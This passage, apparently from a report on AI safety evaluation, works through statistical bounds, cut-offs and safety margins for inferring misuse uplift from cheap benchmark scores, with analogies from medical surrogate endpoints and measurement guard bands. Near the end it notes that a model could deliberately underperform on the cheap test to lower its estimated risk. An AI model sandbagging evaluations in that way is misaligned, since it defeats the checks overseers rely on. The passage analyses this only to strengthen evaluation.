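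They also warn against trusting a high correlation based on few models. Scores on a test of economically valuable work and a test of web search had a correlation of 0.99, but only five models had scores on both. All five were frontier models, and the strongest tended to do best on everything. Six anchors could produce an equally high correlation between an easily measured score and uplift for the same reason.

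Borrowing from benchmarks would therefore replace the assumption that errors are normal with the assumption that uplift is about as predictable as a benchmark score. Zeng and Papailiopoulos could test their version of that assumption by comparing the intervals with hidden scores. To do the same, an evaluator would need to keep some anchor studies out of the calculation. With only six such studies, intervals meant to cover 80% of results but actually covering 60% would still contain at least five of the six results 23% of the time.

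## The view that a few anchor studies cannot carry the claim alone

The percentage attached to each of these bounds is correct only if the assumptions behind the calculation hold. Skeptics argue that a handful of anchor studies is too few to test those assumptions, so the percentage does not account for the most important doubts.

The example shows how much the limit depends on the assumptions. Each limit below comes from the same six anchors and is meant to exceed, in 95% of cases, the outcome of one new model with a score of 60. The harm threshold is 40.

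| Assumptions | Limit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line, equal scatter, normal errors | 37.2 | Passes |
| Curve, equal scatter, normal errors | 39.0 | Passes |
| Straight line, scatter proportional to the score, normal errors | 39.9 | Passes |
| Curve, scatter proportional to the score, normal errors | 42.1 | Fails |
| Straight line, scatter known exactly, errors of any shape | 47.3 | Fails |
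| The new model is exchangeable with the anchors | None | Fails |

The evaluator gets the curve by adding a squared term to the line. At scores of 20 and 70, the fitted curve is 1.4 points above the line, with a 95% interval from about −6 to 9 points. The anchors therefore give no reason to prefer the curve (p = 0.59), but they do not rule out a much sharper curve. Reporting a limit of 37.2 implies accuracy to a tenth of a point, but changing two assumptions that the data cannot settle moves the limit by 5 points and reverses the verdict.

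Some failures of the assumptions may not show up in the data. Suppose that one model in ten helps novices 20 points more than the line implies, because it has a skill that the cheap test does not measure. There is a 53% chance (0.9⁶) that none of the six anchors is such a model. If the line and the scatter were otherwise exactly right, a new model with a score of 60 would have about an 11% chance of exceeding 37.2, compared with less than 1% if no such models existed.

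The risk from failed assumptions can exceed the risk that the interval measures. If the assumptions hold, the model has about a 2.6% chance of exceeding the threshold. Suppose the evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that the assumptions fail badly, and a 50% chance that the model exceeds the threshold if they do. The total risk is then 0.9 × 2.6% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 7%, and about two-thirds of it comes from the possibility that the assumptions fail. The evaluator has to choose the 10% by judgment because it cannot be calculated from six anchors.

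### Confidence in a whole argument

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to quantify confidence in an entire inability argument. They started from a published template for such arguments about cyberattacks and applied Assurance 2.0, a method by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. Its users build a logically valid argument, look for doubts that could defeat any part of it, and then decide whether the remaining doubts are acceptable. They can also assign a probability to each component and combine these into a probability for the conclusion.

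Barrett and colleagues did the calculation for one small part of the argument, the claim that a developer would detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take its AI offline within seven days. This allows one day to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case, and one to shut the system down. The claim that the developer can meet each of these three deadlines needs evidence and a reason to think the evidence is relevant. There must also be no delays between the steps, which makes seven components.

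Assurance 2.0 offers two ways to combine the probabilities. One multiplies them, which is correct if the components are independent. The other adds up the doubts and subtracts the total from 1, which gives a lower bound whether or not they are independent. Barrett and colleagues assumed that the evidence supported the three claims with probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80%, and assigned some doubt to the other components too. Multiplication gave a confidence of 20%, and the second method gave a negative number, which they rounded up to zero. Reaching 95% by either method would require a probability of about 99.3% for each of the seven components.

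A prediction limit would be only one component of an inability argument. If the conclusion depended on all seven of a set of independent components, each with a 95% probability of being true, its probability would be only about 70%.

Barrett and colleagues found several problems with such figures. The components' probabilities often depend on subjective judgements about future events. The components are also not truly independent, since the same staff and budget may handle both detecting an attack and shutting the system down. Adding any component with some doubt lowers the total, so a more thorough argument can score lower than a careless one. Bloomfield and Rushby allow manual corrections for this, which Barrett and colleagues consider ad hoc. Both groups consider the results useful for comparing versions of an argument, but not as absolute levels of confidence.

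They still recommend the process, because searching for doubts improves the argument even when the final number means little. They also ask for common guidelines on assessing confidence and for reviewers from outside the company who try to find flaws in the safety case. For future work, they suggest supporting a claim with several different arguments. If two independent arguments each had an 80% chance of being sound, there would be a 96% chance that at least one was sound.

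They analyzed the response to new attacks, not the inference from a proxy score to harm, and they chose the probabilities for illustration, so their result does not measure how weak that inference is. But the same arithmetic applies to any argument whose components must all hold, and a statistical bound covers only one of those components.

### How far a clean result can shift belief

Kaur asks how much even a perfect test result could contribute. Kaur's evidential ceiling is the largest factor by which one result can shift the odds between elevated and acceptable risk, given a limit on the number of trials. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model gives harmful answers at a rate p or at half that rate. If none of n independent prompts produces a harmful answer, the odds of the higher rate are multiplied by

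((1 − p) ÷ (1 − p/2))ⁿ.

With 520 prompts and a p of 1 in 1,000, this factor is 0.77. An evaluator who started with even odds would still put the chance of the higher rate at 44%. The table gives Kaur's figures for other rates.

| Harm rate p | Clean prompts needed to halve the odds | Clean prompts needed to cut the odds tenfold | Chance that 520 prompts show no harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 458 | 0.5% |
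| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 59.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 94.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 138,629 | 460,514 | 99.5% |

Kaur assumes a developer could run at most 100,000 prompts. If the harm rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even that many clean results cannot halve the odds. Similar prompts make the problem worse. If 520 prompts come in groups of ten and the results within each group have a correlation of 0.1, they provide about as much information as 274 independent prompts.

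Kaur then examined eight public test suites with 250 to 2,100 prompts each. If one model had a harm rate of 1% and another had half that rate, the suites' power to detect the difference would range from 14.9% to 59.3%. Reaching 80% power would take about 3,700 prompts per model. Ruling out a 1% rate for a single model takes fewer prompts, and seven of the eight suites have enough to do it with 95% confidence. Kaur therefore concludes that such tests can support claims about common harms but are far too small for rare, catastrophic ones. However, the harm rates are assumptions, and one of the suites measures unnecessary refusals rather than harm.

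Kaur leaves open what the ceiling would be for uplift trials, but one of the arguments also applies to anchor studies. A failed attempt to get harmful help from a model is evidence of safety only if the attempt is more likely to succeed with a dangerous model than with an acceptable one. If a red-team campaign would succeed with 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, a single failure multiplies the odds that the model is acceptable by nine. If the campaign would succeed with 85% of acceptable models, a failure multiplies those odds by only 1.5. To measure the success rate with dangerous models, evaluators need a model they know to be dangerous. The example has no such model, so the evaluator cannot check whether the cheap test would detect one.

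### Asking experts for the relation

When there are too few anchors to fit a relation, evaluators can ask experts to estimate it. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) did this with Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles. Cybench measures each puzzle's difficulty by how long the fastest human team took to solve it. The experts estimated the chance that a criminal group attacking a large US company would succeed in creating and deploying malware. Forecasters in an earlier study had put this chance at 25% without AI.

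The experts saw five puzzles in order of difficulty, with solution times from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each one, they estimated the group's chance of success if that were the hardest puzzle its language model could solve. They answered alone, discussed their answers in one of two discussion groups, and then revised them. This process took 15 minutes per puzzle.

Of the 20 experts invited, 11 accepted and seven answered every question. The researchers excluded two experts who had misunderstood the task. The estimated chance of success was 30–35% with the models of the time and 40–65% with a model that could solve all of Cybench.

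For the easiest puzzle, the final estimates were all between 25.5% and 30%. For the hardest, the three experts in one group gave 70%, 70% and 75%, while the two in the other group both gave 38%. The first group thought that many criminals lack technical skill, so a model that can solve hard puzzles would help them greatly. The second group thought that creating real malware involves many connected problems, and that solving isolated puzzles is weak evidence of the ability to do so.

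The five estimates for the hardest puzzle average 58%, but none of them is close to that figure. If the five were a random sample of independent experts, the 95% interval for the average opinion would run from 35% to 81%. That interval is too narrow, because the discussions made the estimates within each group more alike. One expert in the second group cited the discussion as a reason for an estimate. A larger panel would narrow the interval for the average opinion, but that opinion could still be wrong, even if the experts agreed.

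### Combining estimates by simulation

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, December 2025) extended this approach to nine types of cyberattack. In its model, the expected damage per year from each type is the product of the number of attackers, the attempts each attacker makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a successful attack.

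Nine human experts estimated these quantities for one of the nine types in a two-round Delphi study, discussing their first estimates and then revising them. Language models playing the part of experts provided estimates on a larger scale. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. For each quantity, an expert gives a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and a probability that the true value lies within that range. The researchers fit a distribution to each answer, repeatedly draw a value for every quantity, multiply the values, and pool the results from all the experts.

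Pooling preserves disagreement that an average would hide. In the Cybench workshop, it would give one cluster of estimates near 72% and another at 38%, so an upper limit would reflect the more worried group. The width of the final interval also depends on whether errors in the different quantities are correlated. Suppose each of four quantities could be half or double its best guess. If the errors are independent and roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, the product is uncertain by a factor of 4. If an expert who overestimates one quantity overestimates all of them by the same factor, the product is uncertain by a factor of 16.

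The results suggested that the AI systems of the time increased the risk in seven of the nine cases. Human experts disagreed more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the amount of damage than about probabilities, and they disagreed more as the benchmark tasks became harder. The simulated experts predicted less total risk than the human experts and were less uncertain, especially about very capable AI. Using them to set an upper bound could therefore produce the narrowest intervals where human experts are least sure. The researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers for now.

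### Checking experts against outcomes

Experts who claim to be 95% sure may not be right 95% of the time. An evaluator can find out how often such claims are correct only by comparing many of them with known outcomes. To show with 95% confidence that an expert's upper limits hold at least 95% of the time, the evaluator would need 59 outcomes, all below the expert's limits, the same number as for a distribution-free tolerance limit. The outcomes could come from other fields, but the evaluator would then have to assume that the expert is equally reliable about AI.

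Little evidence of this kind exists. The forecasts that Parry and colleagues collected before the largest biology trial were well above the actual success rates. Barrett and colleagues tested a panel of 50 simulated experts on 100 general forecasting questions with known answers, and found it better calibrated than the human forecasts on the website Metaculus. But the panel's estimates were less extreme, and a forecaster can be well calibrated without being able to tell which events will happen. For example, if 30% of events happen, a forecaster who gives every event a 30% chance is perfectly calibrated.

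They then used the panel to estimate the probability of each of eight doubts about the cyberattack argument. Seven of the estimates were between 62% and 73%. Over ten runs, the standard deviations were 4 to 7 points, which shows that the panel is consistent but not that it is right.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues tested a human reviewer differently, by falsifying three of the 12 probabilities they had asked the reviewer to check. The reviewer objected to all three. This is evidence that the reviewer paid attention, but the test involved only one person and only estimates of risk without AI.

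### The case for keeping the interval

Supporters of intervals can answer that experts also lack anchors. An expert who estimates the harm from a new model extrapolates from the same kind of small set of studies, using a relation that nobody has written down. Participants in the Cybench workshop disagreed about that relation. Murray and colleagues concluded that more hacking puzzles would not resolve the disagreement, and recommended more direct measurements such as uplift studies. These studies would provide more anchors, which are therefore also the remedy for unreliable judgement.

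A stated bound also has the advantage that later evidence can show it is wrong. If the developer publishes a limit of 37.2 and a later study of the model measures an uplift of 45, that counts against the method. Murray, Barrett and colleagues make the same argument for numerical estimates from experts. If a risk model predicts ten times as much damage and real-world damage does not rise, its makers know they should review it. Numerical predictions in general therefore have this advantage, not only those from a fitted line.

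An evaluator can also combine judgement and data. If an expert predicted all six anchor results before seeing them, the evaluator could use the prediction errors to set a conformal bound with 6/7 coverage, just as with a line fixed in advance.

Expert judgement can also add information that the anchors lack, such as information about the scatter. Suppose experts believe that the scatter is 4 points, and the evaluator gives this belief the weight of ten degrees of freedom, compared with four from the anchors. A Bayesian calculation then lowers the new model's limit from 37.2 to 35.5. If the experts instead believe that the scatter is 8 points, the limit rises to 41.7 and the model fails. The verdict then depends on the experts' belief, but a regulator can see what that belief was and how much weight it had.

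## How a bound becomes a cut-off and a safety margin on the cheap score

The calculations so far were for one model, which scored 60. To get a rule for many releases, a developer can solve for the cut-off, the score at which the chosen bound reaches the harm threshold. The safety margin is the distance from the cut-off to the score at which the fitted line reaches the threshold.

The advantage of a cut-off over a separate bound for each model is that the developer can publish the cut-off before the next model exists, so nobody can pick the kind of bound after seeing which one gives the preferred verdict.

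| Rule | Cut-off | Estimated uplift at the cut-off | Safety margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted line only | 85 | 40 | 0 |
| 95% confidence limit for the mean | 72.0 | 33.5 | 13.0 |
| 95% prediction limit | 64.9 | 29.9 | 20.1 |
| 95/95 tolerance limit | about 51.5 | 23.2 | 33.5 |

These figures and all the other calculations on the example come from the invented anchors and the formulas for the three limits, not from a published source.

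Two of the anchors, with scores of 60 and 70, are above the tolerance limit's cut-off, although their own studies measured uplifts of only 31.5 and 32.5. The developer could still argue that these two models are below the threshold, but would have to base the argument on those studies and not on the scores.

Two scores in the table, 85 and 72.0, are higher than any anchor's score. They are correct only if the line stays straight above 70, where there are no anchors to check it. A curve fitted to the same anchors reaches the threshold at 78 instead of 85. It lowers the cut-off for the mean from 72.0 to 67.5 and the prediction cut-off from 64.9 to 61.5. The safety margin of the prediction limit then shrinks from 20 points to about 17, even though the rule is stricter. Reporting only the margin would make the stricter rule look more lenient, so a developer's report should also include the cut-off.

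The cut-offs are also less exact than their decimal places suggest, mostly because six anchors give a poor estimate of the scatter. If the true scatter is 4 points, 10% of six-anchor sets will show a scatter below 2.1, and another 10% will show one above 5.6. With the same fitted line, scatters of 2.1 and 5.6 would give prediction cut-offs of 74 and 58.

### Solving for the cut-off

Let d be the distance of a score from the anchors' average score, and D the distance of the harm threshold from their average uplift, which is 40 − 20 = 20 in the example. At the cut-off, the estimate plus the allowance equals the threshold:

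b × d + t × s × √(c + 1/n + d²/Sxx) = D.

Here b is the slope, and c is 0 for the mean and 1 for a single new model. Moving b × d to the other side and squaring gives a quadratic equation:

(b² − t²s²/Sxx) × d² − 2bD × d + D² − t²s² × (c + 1/n) = 0.

For the prediction limit, the equation is 0.2085d² − 20d + 315.2 = 0, with solutions 19.9 and 76.1. Adding the average score of 45 gives scores of 64.9 and 121.1. The cut-off is 64.9. The other solution appears only because of the squaring and is the score at which the corresponding lower limit reaches 40. The tolerance limit has no such formula because its factor k changes with the score in a more complicated way, so the evaluator has to try different scores until the limit equals the threshold.

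The cut-off is sensitive to the harm threshold. If a regulator lowered the threshold from 40 to 35 points, the prediction cut-off would fall from 64.9 to 56.0, and the model with a score of 60 would fail.

### A working rule for the margin

Each extra point of score raises the estimate by b. To make room for an allowance on the uplift scale, the cut-off must therefore be lower by the allowance divided by b:

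margin ≈ factor × s ÷ slope.

The factor is the allowance divided by the scatter, s. Dividing s by the slope gives the number of score points over which the line rises by s, here 4 ÷ 0.5 = 8. The smaller this number is relative to the range of scores, the more sharply the test separates more harmful models from less harmful ones. A 20-point margin on one test therefore cannot be compared with a 20-point margin on another.

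The factors are easiest to calculate at the anchors' average score:

| Limit | 5 anchors | 6 anchors | 10 anchors | 20 anchors | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% for the mean | 1.05 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0 |
| 95% prediction | 2.58 | 2.30 | 1.95 | 1.78 | 1.64 |
| 95/95 tolerance | 5.08 | 4.16 | 3.01 | 2.42 | 1.64 |

With six anchors, the rule gives margins of 7.0 points for the mean, 18.4 for the prediction limit and 33.3 for the tolerance limit, compared with exact values of 13.0, 20.1 and 33.5. It understates them because all three limits widen as the score moves away from the average. The error is largest for the mean, whose cut-off is 27 points above the average, and negligible for the tolerance limit, whose cut-off is close to the average. An evaluator can correct the error by recalculating the factor at the provisional cut-off and repeating. For the prediction limit, this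 changes the margin from 18.4 to 20.4 and then to 20.1.

The first few additional anchors help the most. If s and the slope stayed the same, going from 5 to 10 anchors would reduce the tolerance margin by about 17 points of score, and going from 10 to 20 would reduce it by only 5 more. With the prediction limit, the same increases would reduce the margin by 5 points and then about 1 more.

### Where the width comes from

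At a score of 60, the prediction limit adds 9.7 points to the estimate. This allowance has three sources:

| Source | Calculation | Points of uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Scatter around the line | 1.645 × 4 | 6.6 |
| Uncertainty about the line | 1.645 × 4 × (1.138 − 1) | 0.9 |
| Uncertainty about s | (2.132 − 1.645) × 4 × 1.138 | 2.2 |

The number 1.138 is √(1 + h), and 1.645 is the multiplier for an evaluator who knew the scatter exactly. The split between the last two rows depends somewhat on the order of the calculation. If the calculation allowed for the uncertainty about s first, that uncertainty would account for 1.9 points and the line for 1.2.

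More anchors reduce the last two sources but not the first. Even with unlimited anchors, the prediction limit would need a margin of 1.645 × 8 = 13.2 points, which puts its cut-off at 71.8. The limit for the mean gives almost the same cut-off with six anchors. An evaluator who uses it is therefore clearing models that the prediction limit would clear only if the line and the scatter were known perfectly. More anchors raise the tolerance limit's cut-off much more. With 24 anchors at the same six scores, it would rise from 51.5 to about 65.

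The scatter is partly noise in the anchor studies, and larger studies would reduce that part. Suppose, as before, that each study has 3 points of noise and the rest of the scatter is real. With four times as many participants in each of the six studies, the noise would fall to 1.5 points, the scatter to about 3.0, and the prediction margin from 20.1 to 15.9. Twelve studies of the original size would give almost the same margin, 16.2, with half as many participants. Twenty-four studies of the original size, with as many participants as the six larger ones, would give a margin of 14.6.

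On these figures, a developer should study more models rather than run larger studies. But the comparison ignores the fixed cost of each study. Larger studies also mean that the limit applies to a less noisy estimate of the model's true uplift, a benefit the margin does not show.

### When there is no usable cut-off

The method assumes that a model with a low enough score will pass, but this can fail because the allowance also grows at low scores. Far below the anchors' average, each one-point drop in score adds about t × s ÷ √Sxx to the allowance and lowers the estimate by the slope b. If b is smaller than t × s ÷ √Sxx, the bound eventually rises as the score falls. The same condition applies to all three limits.

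The standard error of the slope is s ÷ √Sxx, so the condition means that the slope is less than t standard errors above zero. In that case, the anchors do not show, at the 5% level, that uplift rises with the score. In the example, the slope is 0.5 and t × s ÷ √Sxx is 0.20, so the condition is not met.

It would arise if the anchors had similar scores, which could easily happen if developers paid only for studies of their strongest models. Suppose the six anchors had scores of 60, 62, 64, 66, 68 and 70, with the same fitted line and scatter. Sxx would fall from 1,750 to 70, and t × s ÷ √Sxx would rise to 1.02, twice the slope. The prediction limit would then be below 40 only for scores between 51 and 66. A model scoring 20 would have a limit of 54 and fail, while a model scoring 60 would pass.

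No one would accept this as a rule for release. The evaluator could fix it by assuming that a model with a lower score is no more likely to be harmful. A bound calculated at one score, chosen in advance, would then also hold for all lower scores. This assumption is reasonable for many tests, but anchors like these would provide no evidence for it. It would be better to study at least one weak model, because a wide spread of scores makes the slope more certain.

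A low harm threshold can also leave the evaluator without a usable cut-off. If the threshold in the original example were 15 points instead of 40, the prediction limit would be above it at every score from 20 upwards, and the evaluator could not clear any model within the range of the anchors. With six anchors, the jackknife+ bound has a cut-off of about 73 at 86% coverage but none at 95%, because the bound is infinite at that level.

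### Medicine's counterpart

Medical researchers have a similar problem with surrogate endpoints, quick measurements that stand in for the outcome patients care about. For example, a drug's effect on cancer recurrence may stand in for its effect on survival. Such substitutions can go badly wrong. Molenberghs, Burzykowski and colleagues (2008), in *The meta-analytic framework for the evaluation of surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, recall two drugs that reduced irregular heartbeats but more than tripled deaths. To check a surrogate, statisticians collect trials that measured both endpoints and fit a line that predicts the treatment's effect on the outcome from its effect on the surrogate. Each trial corresponds to one anchor.

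Burzykowski and Buyse (2006), in *Surrogate threshold effect*, introduced the equivalent of a cut-off. The surrogate threshold effect is the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts a non-zero effect on the outcome. On a graph, it is where the prediction limit crosses the line of no effect. Sofeu and Rondeau (2020), in *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints*, find it by solving a quadratic equation, as in the AI example. The direction is reversed, because a drug's effect must reach the threshold while a model's score must be below the cut-off.

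Burzykowski and Buyse proposed the surrogate threshold effect because R² was difficult to interpret. Sofeu and Rondeau trace the difficulty to objections by Gail and colleagues. A perfect surrogate would have an R² of 1, but none does, and nobody can say which lower value is good enough. Unless R² is 1, some uncertainty about the outcome remains however large the new trial is, whereas a trial that measures the outcome directly can keep reducing its error by enrolling more patients. The surrogate threshold effect expresses the remaining uncertainty as an effect that a doctor can compare with the effects of real treatments, but it does not remove that uncertainty.

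The measure also shows when a surrogate is too weak to use. Molenberghs and colleagues examined whether a treatment's effect on eyesight after six months predicts its effect after a year, using 36 centres in one trial, and found an R² of only 0.38. They point out that a large enough effect at six months would still be informative, but that a weaker relation requires a larger and less realistic effect. For AI models, a weak relation would lower the cut-off to scores that no current model has.

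Health authorities apply the idea unevenly. Taylor, Heerspink and colleagues (2025) report in *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments* that there is no international agreement on how strong the relation between a surrogate and the final outcome must be. Germany's quality institute for health care, IQWiG, regards a correlation of at least 0.85, or an R² of about 0.72, as high. The German committee that judges the benefit of new drugs can also accept a surrogate on the basis of its threshold effect. In Britain, *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment* (2024) found that 18 appraisals of cancer drugs relied on 37 surrogate endpoints but quantified this relation for only two.

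Researchers can also use the threshold to plan a trial. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a heart-failure trial designed to detect a gain of 40 metres in a six-minute walk. The researchers had no suitable data on that type of heart failure, so they took the figure from trials in a different disease (high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs) and from the judgement of the trial's steering committee. Manyara and colleagues warn that a relation established in one setting may not hold in another, and a developer who borrows a cut-off from another kind of harm would be taking a similar risk.

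### What the threshold should include

Molenberghs and colleagues divide the uncertainty of a prediction into three parts: error in the new trial's measured effect on the surrogate, error in the fitted relation, and real differences between trials that the relation does not explain. They distinguish two versions of the threshold. The first assumes that the relation is known exactly and shows what the surrogate could achieve with unlimited data. The second includes the error in the fitted relation, so a surrogate that is good enough by the first version can be useless by the second. In the AI example, the corresponding cut-offs are 71.8 and 64.9.

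The example has so far left out the noise in the new model's cheap score, which corresponds to the error in the new trial's surrogate effect. If the score is the percentage of correct answers to 100 independent questions, a score of 60 has a standard error of 4.9 points, or about 2.4 points of uplift. The scatter already includes this noise if the anchors took the same test. But if the developer gave the new model only 25 questions, the standard error would double, the prediction limit would rise from 37.2 to about 40.8, and the model would fail. A developer who gives the new model a shorter test therefore has to lower the cut-off.

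Molenberghs and colleagues also recommend that the threshold be well within the range of effects already observed, and as close as possible to their average. By this standard, the prediction cut-off of 64.9 is acceptable but near the top of the range, and the cut-off of 72.0 for the mean is outside it. Molenberghs and colleagues are sceptical of relations fitted to very few points, and warn that fitting one to five schizophrenia trials could give an R² that is too optimistic or at least unreliable.

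When there are few trials, the usual formula needs to be corrected by taking the multiplier from Student's t instead of the normal distribution. *Tutorial for Surrogate Endpoint Validation Using Joint modeling and Mediation Analysis* (2025) uses the normal distribution, as Molenberghs and colleagues do. In the AI example, that would lower the multiplier from 2.13 to 1.645 and raise the prediction cut-off from 64.9 to 68.9. The risk at the cut-off would then be 8.8% instead of 5%. The other assumptions are hard to test even with the t distribution, so *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices* (2025) describes prediction intervals from a small number of trials only as approximations.

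### A case from bladder cancer

*Evaluating surrogates for overall survival in the adjuvant treatment of bladder cancer* (Sternberg, Squifflet and colleagues, 2025) calculated such thresholds from about as many trials as the example has anchors. It used data on 1,075 patients from nine trials of chemotherapy after surgery to remove the bladder to test whether either of two earlier endpoints could replace overall survival. Disease-free survival ends when the cancer recurs anywhere or the patient dies. Distant metastasis-free survival, which six of the trials recorded, ends only when the cancer recurs in a distant part of the body or the patient dies.

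They measured effects as hazard ratios, which compare the rate of events with and without the treatment. A ratio of 0.70 means a rate 30% lower. For disease-free survival (DFS), the fitted line was

ln(survival ratio) = 0.057 + 0.708 × ln(DFS ratio),

with an R² of 0.69. For metastasis-free survival, R² was 0.90.

| Surrogate | Trials | Ratio at which the line predicts no effect on survival | Surrogate threshold effect |
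|---|---|---|---|
| Disease-free survival | 9 | 0.92 | 0.46 to 0.66 |
| Distant metastasis-free survival | 6 | 0.93 | 0.61 to 0.77 |

The third column is calculated from the published equations. The thresholds are ranges because Sternberg and colleagues required the new trial to predict a statistically significant gain in survival, and significance depends on how many deaths they expect in the trial. Based on the line alone, a treatment that reduced the rate of recurrence or death by more than 8% would be expected to prolong survival. To meet the threshold, the treatment must reduce that rate by 34% to 54%. Metastasis-free survival has the smaller margin, despite being based on fewer trials, because it is more closely related to survival.

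Across the nine trials used to set the thresholds, the average ratio for disease-free survival was 0.70, which is too high to meet even the easiest threshold of 0.66. A new trial with exactly this average effect on the surrogate would therefore not be enough to predict a significant gain in survival, even though the treatment did improve survival on average in the nine trials, with a ratio of 0.82 and a 95% interval from 0.70 to 0.97.

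Sternberg and colleagues checked the relation by leaving out each trial in turn, refitting the line and predicting the omitted result. All nine observed survival ratios fell inside their 95% prediction intervals. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because nine successes out of nine are compatible with a true coverage as low as 72%. They also tested the line on a Spanish trial whose data they had been unable to obtain. That trial reported a disease-free survival ratio of 0.38, low enough to meet the strictest threshold. The line predicted a survival ratio of 0.53, with an interval from 0.34 to 0.83, and the observed survival ratio was also 0.38. The threshold led to the correct conclusion and the interval contained the result, but the estimate was well off.

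The strength of the relation also differed greatly between the pooled groups of patients. The R² for disease-free survival was 0.96 for patients whose cancer had not spread to the lymph nodes and 0.11 for those whose cancer had. A single threshold for both groups would therefore be too strict for the first and far too lenient for the second. A cut-off for AI models could fail in the same way if the cheap test predicted uplift well for one type of model and badly for another. Six anchors would be too few to fit a separate line to each type.

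### Guard bands in measurement

Manufacturers and testing laboratories face a simpler version of the problem when they measure a product against a legal or technical limit. The entry *guard band* in IUPAC's dictionary of chemical terms defines the term as the interval between a tolerance limit and the corresponding acceptance limit, with a width that depends on the measurement uncertainty. In this field, "tolerance limit" means the specified limit that the product must meet, not a statistical tolerance limit. It corresponds to the harm threshold, and the acceptance limit corresponds to the cut-off.

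The international guide by JCGM (2012), a joint committee of measurement organisations, describes simple and guarded acceptance. Under simple acceptance, a laboratory accepts any product whose measured value is within the specified limit. A product measured very close to the limit has about a 50% chance of being outside it. Vaccaro and colleagues propose a form of simple acceptance, because they compare a model's estimated uplift directly with the harm threshold. A model at the cut-off of 85 therefore also has a 50% chance of exceeding the threshold. Under guarded acceptance, the laboratory makes the acceptance limit stricter than the specified limit by a guard band, commonly 2u, where u is the standard uncertainty of the measurement. With a guard band of 2u and normal errors, no accepted product has more than a 2.3% chance of being outside the specified limit.

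One of JCGM's examples is a diode whose breakdown voltage must not exceed −5.40 volts. The measured value is −5.47 volts and u is 0.05 volts, so the diode has a 92% chance of meeting the specification. It would pass under simple acceptance, but a guard band of 2u would move the acceptance limit to −5.50 volts, and the diode would fail.

Unlike a gauge, a cheap score only predicts the property that the specification is about, so the developer has to divide the guard band by the slope to get a margin on the score. The developer also has to estimate u from very few anchors. At the prediction cut-off in the example, u is s√(1 + h), or 4.7 points, and the guard band is 2.13u, or 10.1 points of uplift. The standard guard band of 2u would raise the cut-off to 66, with a risk of 5.8% instead of the 2.3% expected under a normal distribution. Reducing the risk to 2.3% would require a guard band of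 2.87u, which would lower the cut-off to 59, and the model with a score of 60 would fail.

JCGM notes that a wider guard band reduces false acceptances only by increasing false rejections. In the example, a model with a score of 70 has about a 90% chance of being below the harm threshold, yet it is rejected because its score is above the prediction cut-off. Under ISO/IEC (2012), the limit can be set to achieve a chosen probability of conformity for each item, or an acceptable level on average over many items. A developer who applies the 5% to a model exactly at the cut-off is using the first, stricter method. Averaging over all cleared models would allow a higher cut-off, but it would also let the developer offset a risky release with several harmless ones.

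## Whether the next model resembles the anchors: bounds checked against outcomes

Every bound so far, and every cut-off derived from one, assumes that the next model will depart from the fitted relation in the same way as the anchors did. The anchors cannot confirm this because they are all older models. The only real test is to calculate a bound for a new model, wait for the result of the expensive evaluation, and compare the two.

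No measure of harm has enough results to check bounds against outcomes, but METR's time horizon, which measures capability, has enough. A table Donahue published in April 2026 gives both a time horizon and a combined benchmark score for each of 19 models.

### Why new frontier models strain the assumption

Developers mostly need inability claims for their newest models, which tend to score higher than every anchor. In Donahue's table, Claude Opus 4.6 scores 177.0, while the highest score among models released before it is 169.7. Claude Mythos Preview scores 186.6 and also beats all the earlier models on each of the six individual benchmarks Donahue could compare. The limits account for error in the line's slope, but not for the possibility that the line bends beyond the range of the anchors.

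New training methods can also change what a given score implies. The table includes five models released between March 2023 and June 2024, before developers began to release reasoning models, which they train to work through a problem at length before answering. A line fitted to the logarithm of these five models' horizons gives a 95% prediction limit for each of the 14 later models. The first two of those, o1-preview and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were below their limits, and the other 12 were above theirs. METR measured 3.4 hours for GPT-5, against a limit of 1.7, and 12.0 hours for Opus 4.6, against a limit of 3.3.

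Reasoning may not be the only cause of the failure. Three of the five early models have a horizon of 4 minutes although their scores range from 85 to 112, so the fitted line is nearly flat, and a curve might have done better. An evaluator would have taken the poor fit (an R² of 0.54) as a warning, but the prediction limit already allowed for the large scatter and still failed.

Scores on the cheap test can also stop reflecting a model's ability. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, describes two common causes. Models can memorise answers to test questions that appear in their training data, and developers can report only their better results. Donahue cites an earlier comparison of 180 pairs of results in which developers' own figures were on average 1.13 percentage points higher than independent ones.

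Inflated scores on the anchors can undermine an inability claim, because they make a given score appear to indicate less capability than it does. A new model with an accurate score then gets an estimate that is too low. An inflated score on the new model is harmless to the claim, because it raises the estimate and makes the model harder to clear. Donahue found a gap of 6 to 11 points between scores based on developers' results and scores based on independent ones. At the rate horizons rise with scores in recent models, that gap corresponds to a factor of 1.4 to 1.9 in the horizon. An evaluator therefore has to score the new model the same way as the anchors.

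A developer can also train a model to do better on the outcome that is expensive to measure without raising its score on the cheap test much. Donahue suggests that Anthropic may have done this with Opus 4.6 by optimizing it for long independent tasks. A model could also deliberately do badly on the cheap test, which would lower its estimate without lowering what it can do.

### A test with ten anchors

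Ten models in the table, from o1 to GPT-5.2, came out between December 2024 and December 2025. Fitting a line to them gives

ln(horizon in minutes) = 4.944 + 0.0579 × (score − 155.5).

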